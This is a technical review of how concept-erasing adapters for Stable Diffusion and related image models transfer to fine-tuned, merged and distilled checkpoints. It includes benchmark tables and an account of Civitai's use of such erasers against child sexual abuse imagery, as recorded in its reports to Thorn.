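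Lee and colleagues included two erasers that change the denoiser, UCE and MACE, in the same comparison. Both suppressed the dog on the LoRA-tuned model, but UCE changed a cat's pose and MACE removed the cat. This suggests that older denoiser erasers can also transfer, at least to a model whose look has changed only mildly, and that their main fault is damage to other concepts. The only evidence is pictures, and a LoRA for aesthetics would not particularly push the denoiser toward drawing more dogs.

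The second test used Flux, a newer image generator with a different type of denoiser and two text encoders. *TEA* (2026) explains that CLIP gives Flux a single summary vector for the prompt, while T5, a larger language model, supplies the token-by-token sequence. Lee and colleagues replaced only CLIP, so Flux still received the full prompt through T5. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet found nudity. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are sets of ready-made adversarial prompts, and the Ring-A-Bell numbers refer to prompt length.

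| Prompts | Flux | With HiRM encoder | With Diff-QuickFix encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, 16 | 88.42 | 37.89 | 57.89 |
| Ring-A-Bell, 38 | 87.37 | 38.95 | 51.58 |
| Ring-A-Bell, 77 | 87.37 | 44.21 | 64.21 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 25.40 | 9.70 | 12.20 |
| I2P | 4.49 | 3.23 | 4.44 |

HiRM halved the rate on Flux even though the full prompt still reached the denoiser, which is better than Flux's design would suggest. Images also matched everyday captions as well as before. But on Stable Diffusion v1.4, HiRM had reduced the rate on the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts to 0%, so much of the protection did not carry over. Diff-QuickFix scored 6.32% on v1.4, only slightly worse than HiRM, but was 20 points worse than HiRM on Flux. A good score on the base model is therefore a poor guide to how well an encoder will transfer.

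*TEA* describes a similar swap with erased encoders in Flux, again without retraining. The Ring-A-Bell rate stayed at 48.10%, well above the paper's results on Stable Diffusion. Because this rate stood apart from the other two Flux results, the researchers inspected the images before interpreting it, and they do not treat it simply as a failure to erase.

An encoder swap can also work alongside an eraser in the denoiser. When Lee and colleagues trained ESD on Flux itself, 41.05% of the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts still produced nudity. Adding the HiRM encoder reduced this to 12.63%. Adding it to Concept Ablation lowered the rate from 11.58% to 3.16%, although attack success on MMA-Diffusion rose slightly, from 3.20% to 4.40%. Caption matching barely changed with either eraser. Combining the two methods looks more promising than relying on the encoder alone, but neither denoiser eraser was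 transferred from another model, and nobody has published the equivalent test with SPM on DreamShaper.

### What a swap throws away

The main objection to swapping is that it discards whatever the derived model's maker taught the encoder. Some fine-tunes train the encoder and the denoiser together. If a DreamBooth user trains both networks on a trigger word for their dog, the denoiser learns to draw the dog from the tuned encoder's vector for that word. After the swap, the denoiser receives the official encoder's vector, or an erased version of it, and the likeness may weaken or disappear. The same could happen with trigger words for a style, or with tags that a community model learned to follow closely.

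This is an inference from how the two networks fit together. Fuchi and Takagi, Zhang et al., Yin et al., and Lee et al. did not check whether trigger words survive. Their quality scores would probably miss the problem, because they are based on everyday captions, which contain no trigger words. DreamShaper could keep a respectable CLIP score on pictures of buses and kitchens while losing vocabulary that its users depend on.

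How much a swap costs depends on whether the maker changed the encoder at all. A distributor can find out by comparing the encoder's weights in the derived checkpoint with those in v1.4. If they are identical, the swap discards nothing the maker added. If they differ, the add-difference formula offers a possible compromise:

T̃ + (T_erased − T₀)

Adding the erasing change to the derived model's own encoder keeps the maker's changes. However, it is less certain to work than replacing the encoder, because the erasing change was not trained on those weights. In the tests on DreamShaper and Protogen, the researchers always replaced the whole encoder.

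*Erase but Preserve* (2026) instead leaves the user's encoder in place. For each cartoon character, the method optimises a substitute text vector and inserts it when a prompt asks for the character. Vectors optimised on v1.4 also work on v1.5. The paper extends this claim to any model whose encoder has the same architecture and vector length, but meeting those conditions doesn't guarantee transfer. A fine-tuned encoder still produces vectors of the same length, but the denoiser trained with it may respond to them differently.

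## A separate eraser for each model family

SPM transfer and encoder swaps both depend on the derived model still resembling its base. If a derived model differs too much from its base, a distributor can train a new eraser on it and reuse that eraser on the model's own derivatives. This takes one set of erasers per model family, which is more work than a single universal set but far less than one set per checkpoint.

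Some model families need separately trained erasers. SDXL's layers differ in size from those of Stable Diffusion 1.x, so an eraser for one won't load onto the other. To erase Snoopy from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1, Lyu and colleagues trained new SPMs on each model. Their conclusion that SPM generalises to these models therefore applies to the training method, not the eraser file. Their evidence is again sample images. In the SDXL images, Snoopy disappears but other content from the same prompt, such as a sea voyage or a wheat field, remains.

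The choice is harder when the eraser loads but the derived model has had extensive further training, as Pony Diffusion has. According to Stable Diffusion Art's *Pony Diffusion v6 XL*, it is an SDXL model trained on about 2.6 million images, split roughly evenly between anime or cartoon pictures and "furry" art (animal characters with human traits). Some of the images are sexually explicit. Unlike SDXL's prompts, its prompts are strings of tags such as "score_9" and "source_cartoon" instead of sentences.

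An SDXL eraser could fail on Pony in two ways. The denoiser's internal signals may have changed so much that the eraser no longer detects the concept. Users may also prompt for the concept with a tag that had little effect in SDXL, and erasers trained on a concept's name already work poorly when prompts word it differently. Training the eraser on Pony, with Pony's tags as targets, would address both problems.

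### Civitai's recipe

The main practical example comes from Civitai, a website that hosts community models and runs many of them in its own image generator. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, leaked messages described some images made on Civitai as possible child pornography. In December 2023, Civitai responded with a system that automatically altered every request for mature images to keep children out of them.

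In April 2024, Civitai announced that it was using SPMs for the same purpose. An image generator that has learned both adult sexual content and what children look like can combine the two, even if its training data contained no child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Removing either concept should prevent the combination. Civitai said that its SPMs could "retroactively remove the concept of children" from existing models. It reported "promising results" from tests on its platform but gave no figures.

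Civitai later published a recipe, together with Lyu and colleagues' training code:

1. Train a separate SPM for each prohibited concept.
2. Merge the SPMs into one file, as people merge LoRAs.
3. Test the merged file on the situations that the individual SPMs were trained for, and adjust the merge.

The code comes with configuration files for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Pony. Civitai recommends 20 GB of graphics memory for training an eraser on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 48 GB for SDXL, so training one for SDXL needs a much more expensive graphics card.

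Civitai doesn't explain why Pony has its own configuration. Pony derives from SDXL, so the separate file suggests that Civitai did not rely on SDXL erasers transferring to it. This doesn't show that anyone tried the transfer and saw it fail. A configuration file takes little effort to write, and Civitai may have trained on Pony purely as a precaution. Testing an SDXL-trained eraser against a Pony-trained one on Pony would settle whether SDXL erasers transfer, but neither Civitai nor Lyu and colleagues have published such a comparison.

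Civitai probably relied on transfer within each family, because its generator runs many derived checkpoints and three configurations can't provide a separately trained eraser for each. The instructions also repeat Lyu and colleagues' statement that an SPM transfers directly to "similar community models". The practical question is which models differ enough to need their own eraser, and merges make this hard to decide. A half-and-half weighted sum of SDXL and Pony contains half of the weight changes from Pony's extra training, and nobody has tested which model's eraser would work better on it.

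The merging step is also less simple than it sounds. If v_reg,c detects concept c and v_sig,c cancels it, the merged change to a layer is

ΔE = Σ w_c v_sig,c v_reg,cᵀ

where w_c is the weight given to each eraser. With every weight at 1, the merged file does the same as all the separate files at full strength. If someone averages ten erasers instead, each one runs at a tenth of its strength. Civitai doesn't publish its weights. Anyone following the recipe has to find values high enough to suppress every concept but low enough to leave other pictures intact, and may have to do this again for each family.

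### What changes when an SPM runs as a LoRA

Merging erasers into one file also removes a safeguard. Facilitated Transport, the rule that sets an SPM's strength from the prompt, needs a separate γ for each concept. A merged file has only one γ, so any prompt that raises it strengthens every eraser in the file. According to Civitai's instructions, loading even a single SPM as an ordinary LoRA turns the rule off, and the eraser then affects other concepts more.

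Lyu and colleagues measured this effect on v1.4 by erasing Mickey with and without their two safeguards. Latent Anchoring acts during training, so it still protects other concepts when the SPM runs as a LoRA. The table's second row therefore represents an SPM loaded as a LoRA, and the last row represents the full method. The Mickey column shows the CLIP score, and the other columns show FID. Lower is better in every column.

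| Safeguards | Mickey | Snoopy | SpongeBob | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator | Everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.68 | 103.50 | 120.97 | 98.70 | 37.80 | 60.61 | 13.66 |
| Latent Anchoring only | 53.67 | 50.33 | 57.35 | 42.69 | 16.52 | 27.29 | 13.12 |
| Facilitated Transport only | 54.06 | 42.25 | 44.54 | 35.61 | 17.69 | 28.34 | 13.28 |
| Both | 63.04 | 31.28 | 36.02 | 25.62 | 7.40 | 10.67 | 13.25 |

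Without Facilitated Transport, the eraser suppresses its target more strongly but also does more damage to other concepts. Mickey's score falls from 63.04 to 53.67, while Snoopy's FID rises from 31.28 to 50.33. The relative increase is largest for unrelated concepts. The FID for "legislator" is more than two and a half times as high, because Facilitated Transport would have kept the eraser nearly off for such a prompt. The score for everyday captions barely changes.

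Mickey's lower score probably overstates the gain in suppression, since Lyu and colleagues attribute such differences to backgrounds. Any change in the score is also odd, because the test prompts name Mickey and should run the eraser at full strength even with the rule on. One possible explanation is that the eraser's target was "Mickey Mouse", so a prompt with only "Mickey" would match half of the name.

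If so, running an SPM as a LoRA strengthens suppression mainly on prompts that give only part of the concept's name or hint at it. That could justify some loss of image quality in a child-safety filter, because people trying to get around a filter avoid the obvious words.

The loss probably grows with the number of erasers in the file, since each one applies its full correction to every prompt. Lyu and colleagues ran this comparison with only one eraser. In Li and colleagues' work, 50 erasers ruined the celebrity pictures with the rule on, and a merged file may break down with fewer.

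### What Civitai reported to Thorn

Thorn is a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. In April 2024, Civitai joined Thorn's Safety by Design initiative and agreed to report its progress every three months. Thorn bases its published reports on surveys and interviews with the companies, and states that it has not audited their answers. The counts below are therefore Civitai's own. From the third report onwards, they are running totals since April 2024.

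| Report | Where Civitai said it used SPMs | Models removed because they could produce abuse material | Models restored with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, submitted July 2024 | Its own generator only | Not supplied | Not supplied |
| Second, August to October 2024 | No change | 5–10 a month | 1 |
| Third, November 2024 to January 2025 | Its generator and "a single series of models" | 198 | 15 |
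| Fourth, April 2024 to April 2025 | No change | 282 | 15 |

Portnoff (2024) objected in the first *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* that the erasers protected only images made on Civitai's servers. The same models could be downloaded without them. Civitai couldn't say what share of the models in its generator had safeguards. Civitai had no new work to describe for Portnoff's second *Three-Month Progress Report* (2024) because other projects had taken priority.

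By Portnoff's third *Three-Month Progress Report* (2025), Civitai had applied SPMs to one series of models outside the generator and was testing whether it could extend them to everything derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. This would have been the largest test of transfer yet. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) describes the work in the same words three months later, and neither report includes a result. In those three months, Civitai removed another 84 models and restored none, so it was removing models it judged dangerous much more often than repairing them.

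None of the four reports includes a success rate for the erasers. The closest figure is in the third. Civitai had begun scanning the generator's images with its own detectors, which it says are 75% to 80% accurate, and sending flagged images to human reviewers. It counted 178 AI-generated abuse images since April 2024. It also reported blocking 252,511 prompts, or 0.027% of all requests, which implies more than 900 million requests, or about five million for each of the 178 images.

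That ratio doesn't measure how often the erasers failed, because very few users asked for such images, the prompt filter stopped many who did, and the scanners missed an unknown number. Civitai had said it used SPMs to "ensure" that its generator produced no such images. The count suggests that some got past both the filter and the erasers, if they came from models with an eraser loaded. The reports don't specify whether they did.

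A direct test would be illegal in many countries, because testers would have to try to create abuse images. But Civitai's stated aim was to remove the concept of children, and testers could lawfully check much of that by requesting ordinary family scenes, with and without the eraser, and counting how often a child appears. They would need to be careful with checkpoints tuned for explicit images. Repeating the count on several models from each family would also have shown whether Pony needed its own eraser.

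### Whether Civitai still uses SPMs

Civitai seems to have stopped relying on SPMs during 2025, though it has not announced this. The first sign came in January, when Civitai's *Calling All LLM Enthusiasts!* (2025) offered $1,000 for a system that would use a language model to rewrite unsafe prompts. One mode would remove all sexual content, and the other would remove references to minors from any prompt that was also sexual. Civitai said its generator already applied both protections "in another form".

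The article doesn't name SPMs, but it says that the existing protections had worked well on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Pony, the same three families as in the recipe. It also says that the protections could reduce image quality or conflict with users' LoRAs, were hard to use in other generation services and in Civitai's planned video tools, and didn't adapt easily to newer families such as Flux and AuraFlow. Based on Lyu and colleagues' Mickey results, we would expect SPMs loaded as LoRAs to cause this loss of quality.

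In July, Civitai removed some models from its generator because Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) lists Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 and SDXL Turbo among the models withdrawn, along with 563 LoRAs, merges and other derivatives. It states that Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and SDXL's derivatives were unaffected. The families covered by the published recipe stayed in the generator, so the change doesn't explain what happened to their erasers.

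The clearest evidence is *From Regex to Real-Time*, Civitai's November 2025 review of its moderation work that year. It describes SPMs in the past tense, as "LoRAs for supported foundational models" that Civitai had at the start of the year. It says of the whole early system, which also included keyword rules and an outside prompt-scanning service, "It worked. Mostly." SPMs are not in the article's list of what was running by November, which consists of scanning of prompts and other text, classification of images, detection of real people, Thorn's tools for detecting CSAM, and ratings by community members.

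Civitai's later releases are consistent with this. The models it shared on Hugging Face in 2026 include a language model for screening text and a classifier that estimates the age of anime characters. Both work outside the image model, though their release doesn't prove that the generator uses them.

Civitai's main complaint about its early system was that it was slow, because an engineer had to write, review and deploy a fix for each new problem. In April 2025, payment processors required Civitai to block several new categories of content. Civitai says this took hours with its new tools but would have taken weeks under the old system. Separate erasers for each model family are also slow to update. Each newly prohibited concept needs an eraser trained, merged and tested for every family, and a new family has no protection until someone trains erasers for every concept on the list. A prompt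 filter or an image classifier on Civitai's servers can cover a new family as soon as it is added to the generator.

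## Why an eraser can work on weights it was not trained on

Civitai's recipe and Lyu and colleagues' library both require an eraser to work on models closely related to the one it was trained on. Whether it does depends on how the eraser's weight change interacts with the one from fine-tuning.

### When two weight changes simply add up

Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, ΔF the change that fine-tuning or merging made to them, and ΔE the eraser's change. Let f(θ) be the denoiser's prediction for one noisy latent, one prompt and one time step. For a small change δ, a second-order expansion gives

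f(θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jδ + ½H[δ, δ]

J holds the slopes, meaning how far the prediction moves per unit of change in each weight. H holds the curvature, meaning how those slopes change as the weights move. Applying the formula with and without the eraser gives the shift that the eraser causes on each model:

Base model: JΔE + ½H[ΔE, ΔE]

Derived model: JΔE + ½H[ΔE, ΔE] + H[ΔF, ΔE]

The two shifts differ only by the interaction term, H[ΔF, ΔE]. If this term is zero, transfer is exact to second order. The term is proportional to each change, so fine-tuning that moves the weights twice as far in the same direction doubles the mismatch. For a model far from its base, the higher-order terms that this expansion leaves out also matter.

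Exact transfer means the eraser shifts the prediction by the same amount, which doesn't guarantee the concept disappears. A derived model that draws the concept more strongly may need a larger shift.

Within one layer there is no interaction at all. For a given input x,

(W + ΔF + ΔE)x = (W + ΔF)x + ΔEx

and ΔEx is the same whatever the fine-tune did to W. The trouble starts when layers feed into each other. Take two linear layers, where the fine-tune adds F₁ and F₂ and the eraser adds E₁ and E₂. Multiplying everything out leaves an interaction of

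E₂F₁x + F₂E₁x

E₂F₁x arises because the fine-tuned earlier layer changes the eraser's input in the later layer. For a rank-one eraser such as SPM, this term equals (v_reg · F₁x)v_sig. Suppose the dot product of v_reg with the layer's input is 1.0 for Snoopy on the base model, and the fine-tune lowers it to 0.7. The eraser then applies only 70% of its correction. If the fine-tune instead raises the dot product for Pikachu from 0 to 0.3, the eraser damages Pikachu. The other term, F₂E₁x, arises because the fine-tuned later layer alters the correction made in the earlier layer. A real denoiser also has nonlinear steps and multiplies queries by keys in its attention layers, so the two changes can interact in more places.

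ΔF and ΔE can interact even if they are orthogonal, meaning they point in unrelated directions in weight space. For example, F₁ and E₂ are orthogonal because they are in different layers, but E₂F₁x can still be nonzero. *DyME*, a method for loading several erasers together, trains one adapter per concept on v1.4 under orthogonality constraints (*DyME* (2025)). A distributor can train erasers against each other this way, but can't train them against a merge that nobody has uploaded yet.

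Measurements of curvature suggest that the interaction is small near the base model. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) nudged the denoiser's weights in random directions and measured how much the gradient of the training loss changed on concepts the model was supposed to keep. The ratio of gradient change to weight change was uniformly small for tiny nudges and rose as the nudges grew. They measured the curvature of a loss, not H[ΔF, ΔE] itself, and a fine-tune isn't a random nudge. Still, the result is consistent with the expansion's prediction that erasers transfer well to light fine-tunes and less well to heavy ones.

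### What happens to other adapters

Hobbyists had been relying on this kind of addition before SPM appeared. In November 2023, a month before SPM, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *LCM-LoRA*, released an adapter that lets Stable Diffusion produce an image in about four steps. They described it as a "universal" accelerator that users could plug into fine-tuned models without training. To combine it with a style adapter, they used a weighted sum:

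θ₀ + 0.8 τ_style + 1.0 τ_speed

where each τ is one adapter's weight change. The published SDXL images keep the style and need only a few steps. "Universal" had limits even here, because Luo and colleagues trained separate adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from SDXL. The precedent is also more forgiving than erasure. If a speed-up adapter fails, the user sees a bad picture at once, whereas a failed eraser goes unnoticed until someone asks for the concept.

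Researchers at Qualcomm later measured how similar related models are and used the result to move adapters between them. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, split each weight matrix by singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are the directions in which the layer can push its output, the columns of V are the directions it reads from its input, and Σ holds the strength of each pairing. For two models A and B, the similarity of a layer's output directions is

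Φ = ‖U_Aᵀ U_B‖² / n

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries and n is the number of directions compared. A score of 1 means that the two sets of directions span the same space. The same formula with V compares the input directions.

Between v1.5 and Realistic Vision v3.0, an earlier version of the checkpoint that Lyu and colleagues used, the similarities were above 0.8. Some layers of SDXL and SSD-1B scored below 0.4, and the researchers either paired those layers with better matches or left them out. To move an adapter ΔW, they projected it onto the target model's directions:

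ΔW_target = U_t U_tᵀ ΔW V_t V_tᵀ

LoRA-X adapters suit this treatment because they only rescale a layer's 320 strongest existing directions. The same group's ProLoRA, from *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025), transfers ordinary LoRAs from a source model to a target model. It splits the adapter into a part inside the source layer's directions and a part outside them, then projects each onto the corresponding part of the target layer.

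Both studies tested adapters for art styles. The table shows HPSv2, a learned score for image quality and match to the prompt, first for an adapter trained on the target model and then for the transferred one. Higher scores are better. SD Efficient is v1.5 with its most resource-intensive attention blocks removed.

| Source → target | LoRA-X, BlueFire | LoRA-X, Paintings | ProLoRA, BlueFire | ProLoRA, Paintings |
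|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.5 → Realistic Vision | 0.331 → 0.332 | 0.319 → 0.329 | 0.334 → 0.291 | 0.303 → 0.298 |
| v1.5 → SD Efficient | 0.296 → 0.307 | 0.298 → 0.292 | 0.315 → 0.306 | 0.287 → 0.276 |
| SDXL → Realistic Vision XL | 0.319 → 0.319 | 0.333 → 0.325 | 0.321 → 0.308 | 0.326 → 0.305 |
| SDXL → SSD-1B | 0.316 → 0.300 | 0.319 → 0.320 | 0.323 → 0.318 | 0.328 → 0.318 |

Most transferred adapters score within a few percent of those trained on the target model on HPSv2, but HPSv2 is a weak test of transfer. In ProLoRA's origami test on SSD-1B, the model scored 0.271 with no adapter and 0.244 with one trained on it, so a transferred adapter that did nothing would have looked like a success.

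### Projection and plain copying

When people load an eraser onto a community model, the software adds the file's numbers unchanged, with no projection, so the useful comparison is with plain copying.

In LoRA-X's copying test, HPSv2 on SD Efficient fell from 0.307 to 0.124 without projection. The researchers copied only the changes in strength and attached them to the target model's own directions. Loading an eraser keeps its original directions, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary loading.

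The projection may leave the adapter unchanged in much of the network. If a square weight matrix has full rank, its directions span the whole space, so U_t U_tᵀ and V_t V_tᵀ are both the identity and the formula returns ΔW unchanged. Most attention matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5 are square, and the pseudocode in LoRA-X uses all of the target's directions. The good scores on Realistic Vision are therefore partly evidence that loading an adapter unchanged works.

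ProLoRA includes a true copying test, but only from SDXL to SSD-1B. The style distance in the table measures how far the images are from those made with an adapter trained on SSD-1B, so lower is better. The other two rows use DINOv2, which scores how similar images look, so higher is better.

| Adapter | No adapter | Copied | ProLoRA | Trained on SSD-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origami style (distance) | 0.2394 | 0.1968 | 0.0245 | – |
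| DreamBooth subject (similarity) | 0.352 | 0.475 | 0.501 | 0.539 |
| LCM-LoRA (similarity) | – | 0.885 | 0.944 | – |

Copying reduced the style distance by only 18%, or by 31% when Farhadzadeh and colleagues first matched each layer with its closest counterpart. Copying did better with DreamBooth subjects, recovering about two-thirds of the gain from training on SSD-1B. These results are a reason for caution with models that have had layers removed, but they don't show what happens on an ordinary fine-tune, which keeps every layer, because neither study tried plain copying on Realistic Vision.

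Gandikota and Bau (2025) come closer to that case in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*. They trained adapters on SDXL and loaded them unchanged onto four faster versions of it, which keep SDXL's layers but have weights retrained to work in a handful of steps instead of dozens. Four of the adapters were Concept Sliders, which turn an attribute such as age or smiling up or down, and two were for art styles. Despite the retraining, the adapters had a similar average effect on all five models. Across all six adapters, the CLIP score changed by an average of 29.0% on SDXL, 25.3% on DMD2, 26.8% on LCM, 29.8% on Turbo and 28.9% on Lightning.

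Individual adapters varied much more. The smile slider had an effect of 19.7% on SDXL, 33.5% on Turbo and 14.0% on Lightning. An artist can correct for this by moving the slider, but if an eraser loses 29% of its effect, as the smile slider did between SDXL and Lightning, the concept may still appear in images.

Rank may also matter for SPM, which is rank one. When Farhadzadeh and colleagues moved ProLoRA adapters from v1.5 to SD Efficient, lowering the rank from 32 to 1 raised the style distance from 0.0025 to 0.0047 for origami and from 0.0026 to 0.0042 for paintings. For the BlueFire style the distance fell slightly, but the transferred rank-one adapter had an HPSv2 score of 0.126, against 0.265 for one trained on SD Efficient. They attribute the trend to information lost in projection, which does not occur when an eraser is loaded unchanged. A rank-one eraser could still be fragile, because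 it reads only one direction in each layer and the fine-tune might disturb that direction.

### Erasing before or after a merge

Merging gives the clearest case in which the order of operations changes the result. Suppose two parent models each produce a concept signal of 1.0, and the eraser contributes −1.0. If a user merges the parents half and half and then loads the eraser, the signal is

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 − 1.0 = 0

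If someone folds the eraser into one parent before the merge, the signal is

0.5 × (1.0 − 1.0) + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5

Merging an erased model half-and-half with an unerased one halves the eraser, along with everything else particular to the erased model. In the weighted-sum formula, A · (1 − M) + B · M, replacing A with A + ΔE, where ΔE is the eraser's change to the weights, adds (1 − M)ΔE to the merged model. Each further half-and-half merge with an unerased model halves the eraser again, leaving one-eighth after three merges. The add-difference formula, A + (B − C) · M, keeps the whole eraser if it is in A and a fraction M of it if it is in B. If the eraser is in C, the formula subtracts that fraction and may strengthen the concept.

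At a signal of 0.5, an eraser may remove Snoopy completely or not at all. Lee, Mai and colleagues gradually mixed the weights of an erased model into those of the unerased original. Over a wide range of mixtures, images of the target did not visibly change, and a classifier recognised it nearly every time. Then, at a threshold that differed between concepts, recognition dropped abruptly to zero.

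Because of the threshold, an eraser can also lose some strength on a fine-tune and still work. If it needs only 60% of its strength to suppress a concept, a fine-tune that weakens it to 80% causes no visible failure. This could explain why SPM's sample images look so clean on models whose weights have clearly changed. It also means you can't tell from a few clean images how close an eraser is to failing.

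The same study found that separately trained erasures combine well if they start from one model. Lee, Mai and colleagues erased 12 art styles or 12 objects from a Stable Diffusion checkpoint. Erasing the concepts one after another moved the weights steadily away from the original, and the model lost the ability to draw unrelated things. The weights stayed close to the original when they erased each concept from a fresh copy. They then kept only the largest weight changes in each copy and averaged the results. This merging preserved the model's other abilities best overall among the general-purpose remedies they tried.

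The researchers think that models trained from a common checkpoint probably lie in the same low-loss region, so averages between them also work. A fine-tune of v1.5 and an eraser trained on v1.4 are related in nearly the same way. But the weights of the copies in this experiment had changed only as much as an erasure required, and those of a community model may have changed much more. The researchers also warn that the mixing weights have to keep every concept above its own threshold.

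### Models on which the file does not fit

All of this assumes the two models have the same layers. Stable Diffusion 2.x has a different text encoder, which produces vectors of 1,024 numbers instead of the 768 in 1.x. The denoiser's key and value matrices therefore have different shapes, so that part of a 1.x eraser won't load. Trimming or padding the file wouldn't help, because v_reg was trained to recognise "Snoopy" in the 1.x encoder's vectors.

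SDXL also has different layer shapes. Farhadzadeh and colleagues converted their similarity scores into a transfer cost between 0 and 1. It was below 0.5 for every pair of models within the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family or within the SDXL family, and higher for pairs across the two families. An earlier method, X-Adapter, makes v1.5 adapters work with SDXL, but it needs a trained translation module and runs the old model alongside the new one. Generating an image with X-Adapter took 16.1 seconds, compared with 3.7 seconds for SDXL with an ordinary adapter.

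Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace the U-Net with a transformer, so an eraser made for the 1.x U-Net has no matching layers to modify. The erasers in *Mosaic* (2026) change query and key layers in a transformer's separate text stream, which 1.x lacks. For transformers that process text and image in a single stream, *Z-Erase* (2026) had to adapt existing erasure methods before comparing them with its own. HiRM partly succeeded on Flux, but it replaced a text encoder and left the denoiser unchanged.

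### Erasers on few-step models

Transfer becomes possible again within a transformer family, and Ziv and Sharif (2026) tested it with an actual eraser in *Haste Makes Waste?*. They used distilled models, in which a fast "student" is trained to produce in one to four steps what its "teacher" produces in dozens. They trained a nudity eraser on the teacher using EraseAnything, a LoRA-based method designed for transformers, and loaded it onto the student. The pairs were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with its student, Turbo, and Flux Dev with a student they made themselves using a method called SCFM. The Flux student is literally θ₀ + ΔF, because its training added a rank-64 adapter to Flux Dev.

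They compared this with training the eraser directly on the student and, for Flux, with erasing the teacher before distillation. The transferred eraser came closest to the erased teacher's safety but did not match it. The table shows how often NudeNet found nudity in images from 1,000 sexual prompts when they trained each eraser on the model itself. DICE is their own method, designed for few-step models.

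| Model | No eraser | EraseAnything | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.32% | 14.80% | – |
| SD 3.5 Turbo (student) | 32.32% | 29.92% | 3.24% |
| Flux Dev (teacher) | 25.62% | 8.16% | – |
| Flux SCFM (student) | 32.82% | 16.28% | 5.26% |

Based on the ranking, the transferred eraser's rate is between 14.80% and 29.92% on Turbo and between 8.16% and 16.28% on Flux SCFM. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the students are more likely to draw nudity even without an eraser.

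Surprisingly, an eraser trained on the teacher model worked better on the distilled student than one trained on the student by the same method. Ziv and Sharif trace the student-trained eraser's weaker performance to the signal it learns from, which is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the concept in the prompt. Distillation had distorted this signal. The cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's signals was 0.64 for Flux SCFM and only 0.30 for Turbo. An eraser trained on the teacher learns from the undistorted signal, which may more than make up for what it loses in transfer to the student.

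They also checked whether training for speed and training for erasure push the weights in opposite directions. Early in SCFM training, the average cosine similarity between the two sets of gradients stayed within ±0.016, so the objectives hardly conflict. As the two-layer example shows, that doesn't rule out an interaction between them. Their sensitivity test is more informative. The same small random change to the weights moved Turbo's predictions 2.32 times as far as its teacher's, but Flux SCFM's only 1.07 times as far. Heavy distillation has changed the slopes J in the expansion, so the teacher's eraser can't be relied on to produce the same shift.

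The DICE results weaken the case for transfer. DICE trains on the student but changes how the eraser samples noisy images and protects the student's other predictions. It took about five minutes on one H100 GPU and left less nudity in the student's images than EraseAnything left in the teachers' images. A stricter detector still flagged 43.08% of Turbo's images after DICE, down from 66.46%. For few-step models, a method built for the student works better than transfer, which in turn works better than retraining with a method built for slower models.

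## When the derived model has strengthened the concept

Makers of community models often train them to produce the concept that a distributor wants to erase. Chilloutmix's maker recommends it for sexually explicit poses, and Pony Diffusion was trained partly on explicit images. On such models, an eraser trained on Stable Diffusion v1.4 has to suppress a stronger and possibly different-looking version of the concept.

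How much a derived model strengthens a concept seems to depend on the prompt. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested a way of making LoRAs safer to share, measured nudity on three checkpoints using the NudeNet detector. With a LoRA for pixel art, the score was 0.28 on v1.5, 0.55 on DreamShaper and 0.59 on Realistic Vision. With a LoRA for 3D rendering, it was 0.67, 0.63 and 0.74. The two community models roughly doubled the score in the first test and hardly changed it in the second, so a model's reputation is a poor guide to how much extra suppression it needs.

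### The nudity eraser on Chilloutmix and DreamShaper

SPM's evidence on strengthened concepts is mixed. Lyu and colleagues trained the nudity eraser on the single word "nudity", but with stronger settings than their other erasers. They ran 15,000 training steps instead of 3,000, raised the erasing intensity η from 1 to 3, and cut the weight on protecting other concepts from 1,000 to 100. They also doubled the strength γ to 2.0 when generating images. On v1.4, the eraser reduced nudity on the risky I2P prompts by 85.3%.

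They then loaded the eraser onto Chilloutmix and published samples for prompts from the same benchmark. In these samples, the eraser removed most of the nudity that the model produced without it, which is encouraging because Chilloutmix was tuned to produce such images.

One of the failures Lyu and colleagues list came from a prompt for a shirtless Arthur Pendragon flirting with his knight. The eraser worked on Stable Diffusion v1.4, but on DreamShaper it left the characters undressed at γ = 1.0 and clothed them only at γ = 2.0. The researchers concede that the eraser isn't yet good enough for a safe image service.

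Oddly, the eraser failed on DreamShaper, a general-purpose model, but succeeded on Chilloutmix. A handful of pictures isn't enough to show why, especially as Lyu and colleagues don't give the strength they used on Chilloutmix. The Arthur prompt is also an awkward test because it specifies bare chests.

The comparison with v1.4 is also ambiguous. Lyu and colleagues specify γ = 2.0 for nudity tests on the base model. If they used that setting for the v1.4 picture, the eraser failed on DreamShaper at half that strength and worked at the same strength, which would be no evidence that DreamShaper needs a stronger correction. If they ran v1.4 at 1.0, DreamShaper did need more.

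The quoted values of 1.0 and 2.0 may be multipliers on the score from Facilitated Transport, the rule that sets an eraser's strength from the prompt. The word "nudity" doesn't appear in the published part of the Arthur prompt, so the rule would probably fall back on the CLIP similarity between the word and the prompt, which is below 1. If the similarity were 0.4, the eraser would run at 0.4 in the failed case and 0.8 in the successful one, so doubling the multiplier would have brought it closer to full strength without exceeding it.

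Running all 4,703 I2P prompts on both models, at both strengths, would settle most of this. Each of the four combinations would take about four hours on one GPU at Lyu and colleagues' generation speed.

### Size and direction

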